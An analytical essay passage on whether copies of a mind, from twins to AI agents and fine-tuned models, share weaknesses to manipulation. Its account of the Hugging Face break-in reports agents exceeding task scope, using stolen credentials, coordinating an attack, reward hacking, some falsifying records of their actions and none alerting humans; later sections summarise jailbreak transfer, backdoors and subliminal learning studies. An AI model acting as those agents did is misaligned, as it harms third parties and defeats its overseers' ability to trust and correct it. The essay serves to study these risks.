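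But some of the differences between twins may be temporary. *No luck replicating the immune response in twins*, a commentary on Brodin and colleagues' study, points out that they tested each twin only once, although many immune measures vary widely within one person. Brodin and colleagues repeated 182 of their measurements on the same donors over time, and only 26 of those measurements had 95% of their results within a third of the average. As in the tests of persuasion, such noise makes twins look less alike than they are. Brodin's group acknowledges in its later study that researchers still disagree about the size of non-heritable influences.

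The commentary also describes a puzzle that matters more for copies, which is that immune diseases are often highly heritable even though the cells and proteins researchers can measure differ so much between twins. One explanation it offers is that immune function emerges from a network of interactions that nobody fully understands. Twins could then differ in most of the parts and still be liable to the same disease. Likewise, the company might find that the claims copy and the railway copy differ on most of two hundred measures, yet both might still give in to the same caller.

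*Monozygotic Twins Concordant for Common Variable Immunodeficiency* describes identical twins who both had a disorder in which the body makes too few antibodies. At 50, after 25 years in separate households with different jobs, they had strikingly similar immune profiles, and neither showed any sign of cytomegalovirus. This fits the idea that twins' immune systems diverge because of particular infections rather than the passage of time. But they are a single pair, and doctors noticed them because they had the same disease, so we can't tell from them what is typical.

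If encountering a manipulator is like catching an infection, a year of uneventful work will do little to make the copies differ. The copy that handles claims may change a good deal after someone tries to defraud it. The copy that works for the railway has met only train drivers, so it will probably be about as easy to fool as it was when it was copied.

### Training people to resist manipulation

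Psychologists have borrowed the idea of immunity for "inoculation" training, which teaches people how manipulative messages work, often by showing them a weakened example, before they encounter real ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that this training makes people less susceptible to particular false claims and to general techniques of manipulation.

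The protection fades, however. Researchers usually report such effects as d, the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* cites an earlier study in which d fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week. In another, the effect of media literacy training started smaller and fell from 0.20 to 0.08 in the United States and from 0.13 to 0.05 in India.

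We can apply the threshold model to two copies. Suppose an attacker has refined a message until it fools half of all untrained minds, and the copies' liabilities correlate at 0.8. If neither copy has been trained and the claims copy falls for the message, the railway copy has an 80% chance of falling for it too. If only the railway copy has been trained, and the training lowered its liability by 0.95 standard deviations (d = 0.95), that chance falls to about 33%. A week later, when d has dropped to 0.28, the chance is back up to about 67%.

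This calculation assumes that the effect measured by questionnaires also applies to a live caller. Most of the studies measure whether people find false claims credible or would share them, and a persistent caller who responds to every doubt is probably harder to resist.

Reminders do a good deal to prolong the effects of training against misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Training by text or video could still work after a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade sooner. Exercises that strengthened people's memory of the training made its effects last longer. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which the benefit of a 15-minute game had worn off after two months, but lasted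 for three months when participants took repeated tests. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* notes that the details of this decay are still unclear because most studies haven't tracked it closely.

If frequent tests help the copies remember the lesson, their jobs will affect how well each one remembers it, even if all thousand take the same course. Dishonest claimants will give the claims copy regular practice, while the railway copy may have forgotten most of the course by spring. The course itself lowers the chance that any copy falls for the message, but just after it the copies will be about as similar in their susceptibility as they were before.

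### How well twins stand in for copied minds

The largest difference between twins and copies of an adult is that twins start with the same genome, while copies start with the same developed brain, including all its memories and every weakness the original acquired by chance. Copies should therefore show higher concordance than twins.

To estimate how much higher, we can compare people with themselves a month later. On the personality questionnaire that the Minnesota researchers used, the median correlation between scores taken 30 days apart was 0.89. If the 0.11 shortfall from a perfect correlation is all noise, two copies should also correlate at about 0.89 a month after copying. If it is all real change, and the copies change independently, they should correlate at 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.79. (These correlations are across many pairs of copies, each from a different original.) Identical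 twins correlate at about 0.5.

If susceptibility to a message that fools 10% of people behaves like these personality scales, a correlation of 0.5 gives a concordance of about 32%, and correlations of 0.79 and 0.89 give about 56% and 67%. Concordance between copies would fall over the months, perhaps faster than the questionnaire results suggest, because most people keep the same job and home for those 30 days, while copies may start new lives immediately.

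Age probably slows the divergence. The mice were young when their experiment began, and three months is a substantial part of a mouse's life. Much of the divergence between twins also happens while their brains are still growing. If Hanson is right that older minds become less flexible, a year will change fifty-year-old copies less than it changes children, which keeps concordance high. But a digital mind on fast hardware could live through many years of experience in one calendar year, which would lower concordance.

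Copies also share software and instructions, which raises their concordance, and separated twins have nothing comparable. Warnings can lower it. If the claims copy notices that someone has cheated it and tells the other 999 within the hour, they are less likely to be cheated too. Twins can also warn each other, but a digital mind might be able to pass on the memory itself, giving the others something closer to the experience of having been cheated.

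Retraining has the least predictable effect. A course for people lasts hours and may lose most of its effect in a week. Developers could change a digital mind much faster and more deeply by altering the connections that a disposition depends on, and they could save the result so that it doesn't fade. If each office retrains its own copy for its own work, concordance could fall well below that of twins, provided the retraining changes the dispositions that the caller exploits. If the company retrains one copy and replaces the other 999 with copies of it, a year's worth of differences between them disappears. The new version may be harder to fool, but all thousand will share any weakness that remains or that the retraining introduced.

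## AI agents with the same weights and different tasks and memories

An *AI agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the result of each step before taking the next. Companies already make copies of agents, and can start thousands with the same weights and give each its own task. These copies are identical until they receive their instructions, so they start out more alike than any twins or inbred mice. Their weights stay identical while they work.

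### Chance, context and memory

Some of the differences between such agents arise by chance. At each step, a language model gives a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each drawn word becomes part of the context for the next draw, so one unusual word can change what the agent writes and does afterward. Suppose two agents with the same instructions have a 99% chance of drawing the same word at each step, as long as all their earlier words matched. The chance that their first 1,000 words all match is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

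These small differences can decide whether a long task succeeds. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. The weights and the task were the same each time. (With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.)

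Completing an attack is a skill and giving in to one is a weakness, but chance affects both in the same way. Suppose every copy has a 30% chance of giving in to an attacker. A copy that refuses is then no more resistant than one that gives in, and the attacker can try another copy.

Like noise in the twin studies, chance also makes copies look less alike than they are. Suppose an attacker has 100 approaches, of which 90 never work on this model and 10 work 30% of the time. An approach picked at random works 3% of the time. Once it has worked on one copy, it must be one of the ten, so it has a 30% chance of working on the next. In general, if p is an approach's chance of working on any one copy,

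concordance = (average of p²) / (average of p)

Here, an approach that worked on the first copy has a 0.009/0.03, or 30%, chance of working on the second, even though both copies have exactly the same weakness.

Context and stored memory, such as a saved warning about impostors, can produce more lasting differences than chance does. A researcher could measure the effect of chance by running one agent many times from the same starting point. They could then change only the current task to measure the effect of context, and remove only the saved notes to measure the effect of memory.

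### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case was an unplanned experiment on copies. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found and used an improvised message board. About 700 of these went on to take part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

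*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the three investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

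The agents did not all run the same model. OpenAI searched for transcripts that showed contact with the board and found 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. According to its longer technical report, OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents.

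About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model and about 5% ran Sol. Combined with the transcript counts, this means that roughly 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined, compared with 29% of Sol's. Wijk and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the two groups may have run at different times or for different lengths, so we can't credit the whole gap to the weights. But the research model alone provides about a thousand near-perfect copies. (OpenAI mentions a family of saved versions of this model, so it is possible that a few agents had slightly different weights.)

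Differences in their tasks affected which agents found the board. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. The agents that found the board while looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of the impossible tasks.

### Why 700 of 1,200 is neither independence nor uniformity

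The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents we count.

| Group | Agents | Joined the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents started | At least 20,000 | About 700 | At most 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 700 | 58% |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 480 | Over 90% |
| Other agents that used the board | About 670 | At most 220 | At most 33% |

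The first row counts "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000, and the last row is the second minus the third. Wijk and colleagues do not directly explain why about 500 agents on the board didn't join the attack, but their figures suggest that timing was the reason. The board opened late on July 8 and the attack took off on the morning of July 11, so an agent could have left before there was an attack to join. Once the attack was under way, nearly all agents on the board took part, and newcomers joined very quickly. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something external shut them down.

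The agents clearly did not all act alike, because 500 of those that used the board did not join. Most of those 500 probably differed from the agents that joined in opportunity rather than character. The 3.5% in the first row is even less reassuring, because most of the agents in that row never saw the board and so had nothing to resist.

The total of 700 can't by itself rule out that the agents joined independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had a separate 58% chance of joining, we would expect about 700 to join, give or take 17. Counting pairs doesn't help either. Given that one agent joined, the chance that another did is 699 in 1,199, which is again 58%, as it would be in any single incident with the same total. Measuring concordance would require many incidents, including some in which the board existed and nobody attacked anything.

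The timing is much stronger evidence. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Over the following hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Hundreds of agents with separate tasks would have been very unlikely to turn to the same company on the same morning independently. If that one agent had failed, the total might have been far lower. For estimating risk, the 1,200 agents may have counted as only a few independent minds, though we can't tell how many from a single incident.

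### Shared dispositions and mutual influence

Agents with the same weights may act together because they have the same inclinations or because they follow each other, and both seem to have happened here.

Several agents had the same idea with no sign that one had copied another. The agent that started the board did not know that a similar one had been started about five hours earlier in the same set of runs. Two agents also set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe the second did so independently. Agents seemed to understand each other's very terse messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

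The inclination to leave messages may already have been in the weights. OpenAI reports that agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in May, and that it trained the research model while a board for such notes existed. OpenAI does not show that the model learned the habit during that training. If it did, training turned the experience of some agents into a disposition of all later ones.

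The evidence that agents influenced each other is more direct. The agent that first found working Hugging Face credentials immediately posted them to the board. When another agent reproduced the method for extracting data and posted it, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator.

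Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the system that scored their tasks | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
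| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most agents therefore had a goal of their own that the attack might serve, and they shared it because their tasks were similar. But they learned from the board that the opportunity existed and that other agents were taking it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

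Messages could also stop a failure from spreading. On July 9, one agent urged another to try something that might restart its working environment. The second agent tried it and went silent. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the damage was permanent and posted warnings not to repeat the test. Agents then became much more cautious about such experiments. If a company's copies exchange messages, those messages could spread a failure or help prevent it from recurring, depending on whether the copies recognise it as a failure.

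The influence also reached agents with different weights. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. A shared memory can pass on a failure to any agent that is able to use what it finds there.

### What no agent did

The agents varied in how far they went. At least 20% of those in the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded, in every known case as a small test. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack, but despite their different tasks and histories, none of the agents did.

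If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would have done so is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. So the chance per agent must have been much lower, or the agents' decisions to stay silent were correlated. Of the few agents that considered alerting someone, some saw no easy way to reach a person, and others thought reporting was not their task. A person in the same position might have looked harder for a way. For a company that hopes at least one copy in a thousand will report the others, the absence of any report is a worse result than the number of agents that joined the attack.

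For these counts, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read and classify the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They did not notice it lying deliberately, but could not rule that out. A reviewer that shares weights with some of the agents it reviews may also share their blind spots.

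### One image and a million agents

Two years before the incident, researchers had deliberately tried to spread a failure through copies. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) simulated up to a million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, a small model that reads images and text. The agents had different roles and chat histories, and each kept a collection of images in memory. In every round they paired off at random and talked about an image that one of them had retrieved.

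The researchers altered an image's pixels until it caused the model to produce harmful output. They also designed the image so that agents would tend to retrieve it and pass it on. They placed it in the memory of a single agent and took no further action. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the agents had been infected.

This comes close to the attack on a whole clan that Bostrom and Shulman imagined. Separate roles and histories did not protect the agents, presumably because the image exploited their shared weights. But the agents were simple, the model is now old, and each agent had a history of only a few rounds of conversation rather than a year of work. The result shows that some differences in context are too small to stop a well-prepared attack, but not that all are.

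The Hugging Face incident adds evidence from much more capable agents doing long tasks, some lasting days. Nobody had prepared a harmful input for them. The agents shared ordinary information, such as a password or a report that something had worked, and decided to use it. A filter that looks for strange images or hidden commands could easily miss such messages. The spread also depended on the agents' goals, so it might have been much slower among agents with solvable tasks.

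### Individuality and weakness

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) gave a group of agents the same model and no initial personalities or memories. The agents moved around a simulated space and exchanged messages with those nearby. As they talked, they came to differ in their behaviour, the emotions they expressed and their results on a personality test.

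So interaction and memory can make agents on the same weights differ in what an observer would call character. But the study measured style. It did not try the same manipulations on each agent to see whether agents with different personalities gave in to different ones.

The agents at OpenAI also developed different roles. The agent that started the board and the one that became its busiest early coordinator had the same task, but the second arrived ten hours later with a much larger budget and its predecessor's notes. Its reasoning shows that it used the notes to avoid repeating work. It then organised hundreds of other agents, which its predecessor had not done on that scale. The larger budget and the notes plausibly explain the difference, though chance may have played a part.

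A few agents resisted. One judged the activity against Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete the company's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). So agents with the same or similar weights could reach different moral judgements about the same attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. We also don't know whether the agent that stayed out would do so again if someone restarted it from the same point, so its refusal may have been luck rather than a stable difference.

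The best sign that experience changed an agent's weaknesses comes from cases where some agents persuaded others to sacrifice their tasks. Many agents had used a forbidden method to work out the answer to their task. They called themselves "poisoned" because they believed the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them, though OpenAI ran no such check. Some then agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might give the others useful information.

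Recruiters used these histories, looking for agents with little budget left and telling poisoned ones that they had nothing to lose. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment and then tried to postpone it. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead. A second reluctant agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but it also gave in, reasoning that its prospects might already be "near zero".

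Here an argument worked on agents partly because of what had happened to them since they started. An agent that had not seen the forbidden answer would have had a good reason to refuse. An AI system picked out these few cases because they were striking, and nobody counted how many agents refused similar requests. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to send the same request many times to agents with and without the damaging experience. If such tests confirmed the difference, the company's copies could become vulnerable to different arguments over the year even if their weights never changed. A caller who learned that the claims copy had made a serious mistake could tell it that its career was over anyway, but that argument would not apply to the railway copy.

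## Fine-tuned models and the jailbreaks of their base model

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same weights, so they could differ only through chance and context. But companies often fine-tune a model for each job, which gives every copy slightly different weights. Researchers can develop a jailbreak on the base model, try it unchanged on the fine-tuned copies, and count how often it still works.

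Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, did this with eight publicly released chat models, including Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of five sets of examples: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of school mathematics. Each set had between 8,000 and 80,000 examples, and the training went through it once. The 40 fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when asked plainly.

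Tan and colleagues then used a standard method to prepare attacks on each base model for 100 harmful requests. These attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time on the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, compared with 47.4% for attacks prepared directly on those versions. An AI model classified answers as harmful or not. To check it, two people read 50 answers that it had counted as successes. They found specific harmful instructions in 37, while the other 13 complied with the request but were vague.

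### From success rates to concordance

The 24.4% is the share of all 100 attacks that worked on both the base model and the fine-tuned version. Concordance leaves out the attacks that failed on the base model. On the base model, Llama-2-7B, 45% of the attacks worked, so the concordance is 24.4 divided by 45, or about 54%.

| Base model | Standard attacks: worked on base | Standard attacks: worked on both | Concordance | Selected attacks: worked on both | Concordance |
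|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 62.6% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 75.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 89.0% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 71.0% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 86.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 67.2% | 67% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 85.6% | 86% |

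The concordances are approximate, because the success rates on the base models come from a separate experiment that may have used different prompts.

With the standard method, between 36% and 56% of the attacks that worked on a base model also worked on its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning therefore stops roughly half of the attacks developed by someone with access only to the base model.

However, the fine-tuned versions were about as easy to attack directly as their base models. For Llama-2-7B, direct attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time on the fine-tuned version and 45% on the base model. Across all eight models, the fine-tuned versions ranged from 1.8 percentage points harder to attack to 5.6 points easier. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which attacks worked without making the models more resistant.

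The last two columns of the table describe attacks that Tan and colleagues selected because they were likely to transfer, again without access to the fine-tuned model. These worked on both models 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, with concordances of 67% to 89%. On two other collections of harmful requests, the rates ranged from 54% to 93%. So fine-tuning protects fairly well against an attack that happens to work on the base model, but much less well against attacks chosen because they are likely to transfer.

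Even without such selection, a low transfer rate for one method can be misleading. Only 17.2% of the standard attacks carried over to the fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-7B, but 78.6% of the attacks made with another existing method did.

A caller who has fooled the claims copy and tries the same attack on another copy would be transferring it between two fine-tuned models, rather than from the base model to a fine-tuned one. Tan and colleagues also tested this kind of transfer, using the five versions of Llama-2-7B. Attacks prepared on one version had moderate but consistent success on the others, even when one version was trained on mathematics and the other on general instructions.

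### How much of this comes from a common origin

To attribute these failures to a common origin, we need to know how often the same attacks work on unrelated models. Tan and colleagues prepared attacks jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna, a chat model that other developers had made from Llama 2. The attacks worked on 40.2% of requests to fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. On versions of the other seven base models, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 21.8% and averaged about 9%. These attacks were therefore more than four times as likely to succeed on models that shared the common origin.

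The 40.2% is also well above the 24.4% for standard attacks prepared on Llama-2-7B alone, as expected if an attacker with two related copies can find attacks that depend on what the copies share.

For the selected attacks, it mattered much less whether the target was a version of the base model the attack came from. Many succeeded more than 60% of the time on fine-tuned versions of unrelated models, though attacks from Llama-2-13B worked only about 37% of the time on versions of other models. Attacks usually worked best on versions of their own base model, but those from Qwen-7B worked better on versions of DeepSeek-7B.

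The threshold model predicts this pattern because a better attack raises the base rate for every model. If an attack works on 60% of unrelated models, it can't be twice as likely to work on a related one.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) reported more reassuring results in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They tested short strings of text, meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, on 13 open models. The strings transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. Those from Llama-2-7B didn't work reliably on Llama-2-13B, or the other way round.

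This result is compatible with Tan and colleagues' result because the two Llama models aren't copies of each other. They have the same developer, but they differ in size and were trained separately from scratch. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the attacks from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna also almost never worked on versions of Llama-2-13B (0.6%).

Meade and colleagues found that how well the strings worked depended heavily on the method of safety training. Developers had trained six of the 13 models on judgements of which answers were better (preference optimisation), and the other seven only on examples of good answers. Strings prepared on models in the second group had almost no effect on the six. Even strings prepared directly on Llama-2-13B, one of the six, raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. The other seven models looked safe because they usually refused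 harmful requests that came without a string, but the strings worked on them far more often.

Meade and colleagues describe the six models as extremely hard to jailbreak. Newer attacks have weakened that claim. Tan and colleagues' selected attacks worked on Llama-2-13B for 82% of requests. Still, the original's training can matter more than anything its copies learn later. If all thousand copies come from a resistant original, a weak attack may fail on every one.

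### Similar models without a common origin

Attacks could transfer between unrelated models because the models have come to process text in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 models from three families. They applied 33 known types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers per model to each of the resulting 10,329 inputs.

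The researchers also measured how similarly the models represent ordinary text. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. Prompts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the most similar representations in one model and checked how many of these were also among the 100 most similar in another model.

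When two models were very similar by this measure, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. For less similar pairs, the prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. Similarity was measured using only harmless prompts, so it can't simply reflect both models refusing the same requests.

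Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless instructions, along with some of its own refusals of harmful requests. The two models' representations became more similar, and attacks prepared on the trained model worked better on the other.

So models can come to share weaknesses after they start training separately. If the company's copies learn from each other's letters and reports, they could become more alike again, even if nobody passes on an unsafe answer. Copies that learn only from their own work would not have this influence.

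Earlier studies of other kinds of model also found that weaknesses pass from a base model to its descendants. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024), inputs that fooled a text classifier also fooled its fine-tuned descendant 78.57% of the time on average. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found inherited weaknesses in models that process both images and text. It also found considerable transfer between models whose image-processing parts had different designs, so a common origin didn't fully explain the transfer there either.

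### Why light training leaves so much in place

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only as far as the new examples require. Fine-tuning on insurance letters creates little pressure to change how a model handles a disguised request for a poison recipe, because the letters contain no such requests.

The changes are also small. For one of their general sets, Tan and colleagues used 20,000 examples in batches of 16, which makes 1,250 updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. With Adam, a common training algorithm, an update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. If the updates to a weight went in random directions, the total change would be about 0.00001 × √1250, or 0.00035. Typical weights in such models are around 0.02, so this is a change of about 2%. (If every update went in the same direction, the change could reach 0.0125, but that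 is unlikely for most weights.)

A simple approximation shows when an attack should survive such a change. Let m(c, θ) measure how strongly a model with weights θ leans towards complying with input c rather than refusing it, so that it complies when m is positive. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small δ, then

m(c, θ + δ) ≈ m(c, θ) + δ · g

where g describes how m responds to a small change in each weight. An attack that barely worked on the base model will fail if fine-tuning pushes m down even slightly. One that worked by a wide margin will survive unless the push is large. This could explain why half of the standard attacks failed on fine-tuned versions while most of the selected ones survived. It also fits Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger attacks on one model are more likely to work on another.

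The fine-tuned versions also seem to keep much of how the base model represents text. Tan and colleagues built a simple test to predict, from Llama-2-7B's representations alone, whether an attack would carry over to a fine-tuned version. Using representations from about the 15th layer onward, the test was right roughly 75% of the time or more. This held even for the version fine-tuned on mathematics, which they had left out when building the test. So the base model already contains much of the information about which attacks will carry over.

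Changing far fewer weights made little difference. In *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, developers leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. For a layer with weights W₀, the new layer uses

W = W₀ + s · BA

where B and A are two thin tables of trained numbers and s sets the strength of the change. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the additional weights amounted to about 0.06% of the model. For Llama-2-7B with one of the general training sets, the selected attacks worked 72% of the time after LoRA and 69% after ordinary fine-tuning.

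### How much training it would take

Tan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the training examples for one version of Llama-2-7B, and the selected attacks' success rate stayed about the same. A further round of training on human preferences lowered the rate by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the base model. The attacks succeeded somewhat less often, 52% to 64% of the time, on fine-tuned versions of two models with 70 billion weights, but the researchers had fine-tuned these only with LoRA.

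All of these models received very little fine-tuning compared with the training of their base models. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the largest fine-tuning set averaged 200 tokens per example, it contained 16 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. A copy that learns from its work all year could receive much more training than this, and these experiments don't show how much it would take for the shared jailbreaks to stop working.

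Some evidence suggests that other traces of a common origin last much longer. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared over 110 pairs of models and could tell from patterns in the weights whether two models had a common base. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a signature of a model's origin survives continued training on very different text. The study tests its method on descendants of Llama-2-7B with between 5 million and 500 billion tokens of further training, the larger figure being about a quarter of the amount used to train the original model.

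These signatures can help show whether one model was copied from another, but they aren't weaknesses. A descendant model could keep its signature after losing every jailbreak it once shared with related models. The studies therefore give some reason to expect that part of the shared structure lasts, but they don't show that the shared vulnerabilities do.

### Traits that spread through harmless data

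Models with a common origin may also be able to pass traits to each other in ways outsiders can't easily see. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators, then trained a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the training.

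The effect appeared when the teacher and student had started from the same model, but not when they had started from different ones. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for expecting a common start to matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + δ. For small δ, their outputs on the training inputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about

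ηJᵀJδ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by the teacher's own change:

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the topic of the training data. A student that starts from other weights has no such guarantee, because the teacher's change may have quite different effects there.

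The argument concerns only the direction of one small step, and the effect may be too weak to matter in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the weights of the open models studied were trained, and that with LoRA it was strongest for an intermediate number of added weights. The effect also depended on the instructions given to the model. In one experiment, a student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. This fell to 19.9% when the researchers replaced the standard instructions it had seen during training with ones that called it ChatGPT, and to 12.9% when they gave it no instructions.

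Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found the effect more widely, in five open models and with several kinds of training data. They measured changes in the probability of each possible answer, which can reveal shifts too small to change the student's usual answers. But they also used LoRA, so the objection from Nief and colleagues still applies.

Zhao and Zhong also found that the student often acquired a trait close to the teacher's rather than the same one. A teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those it was a closely related one.

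The five models were fairly similar in which groups of traits moved together, with typical correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. Unrelated models thus seem to organise some concepts in similar ways, which may partly explain why strong jailbreaks transfer between them.

The risk for the company is that one copy picks up a bad disposition and passes it to another through work that looks harmless. If the company fine-tuned the railway copy on letters the claims copy wrote after becoming too trusting, a person who checked the letters might find nothing wrong. The size of the risk depends on the training method, and current evidence suggests that training all the weights would reduce it, at least in the small models that researchers can study openly.

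### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can also give a copy weaknesses that its base model didn't have. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that even harmless training data weakened models' safeguards somewhat. Meade and colleagues cite several studies with similar results, and others in which fine-tuning inserted a backdoor.

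Nief and colleagues cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, which found that narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In the best-known example, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code without telling users, and it then gave harmful advice on other subjects.

Training a model to do better at an ordinary task can also make it easier to fool. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) fine-tuned ten older or small language models and attacked them with slightly altered texts. When GPT-2 learned to recognise hate speech, its accuracy improved by 3.67%, but the success rate of the attacks rose by 20.4%. The share of training runs that made a model more vulnerable ranged from 41.7% for Phi-2 to 100% for RoBERTa. These attacks cause a model to misclassify a text, which isn't the same as persuading a chat model to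 help with a crime.

Tan and colleagues found much less damage than Qi and colleagues did. Their fine-tuned models still refused plain harmful requests, and direct attacks on them succeeded, on average, only about 2 percentage points more often than attacks on their base models. The training data, or how strongly the training changed the weights, may explain the difference.

A copy does become different from the others when its own training gives it a new weakness. If fine-tuning on insurance letters makes the claims copy too willing to accept claimants' stories, the railway copy won't have that problem. Concordance for such failures would be low, but the company would be no safer, because the claims copy would have this weakness in addition to those it shares with the other copies.

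### Attempts to remove the shared weakness

The simplest remedy is to include safety examples in the fine-tuning data. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the success rate of the selected attacks only from 69.6% to 66.6%. For the other base models, the rate fell by 4 to 20 percentage points, and the average reduction across all eight was 11 points. In every case, more than half of the attacks still worked.

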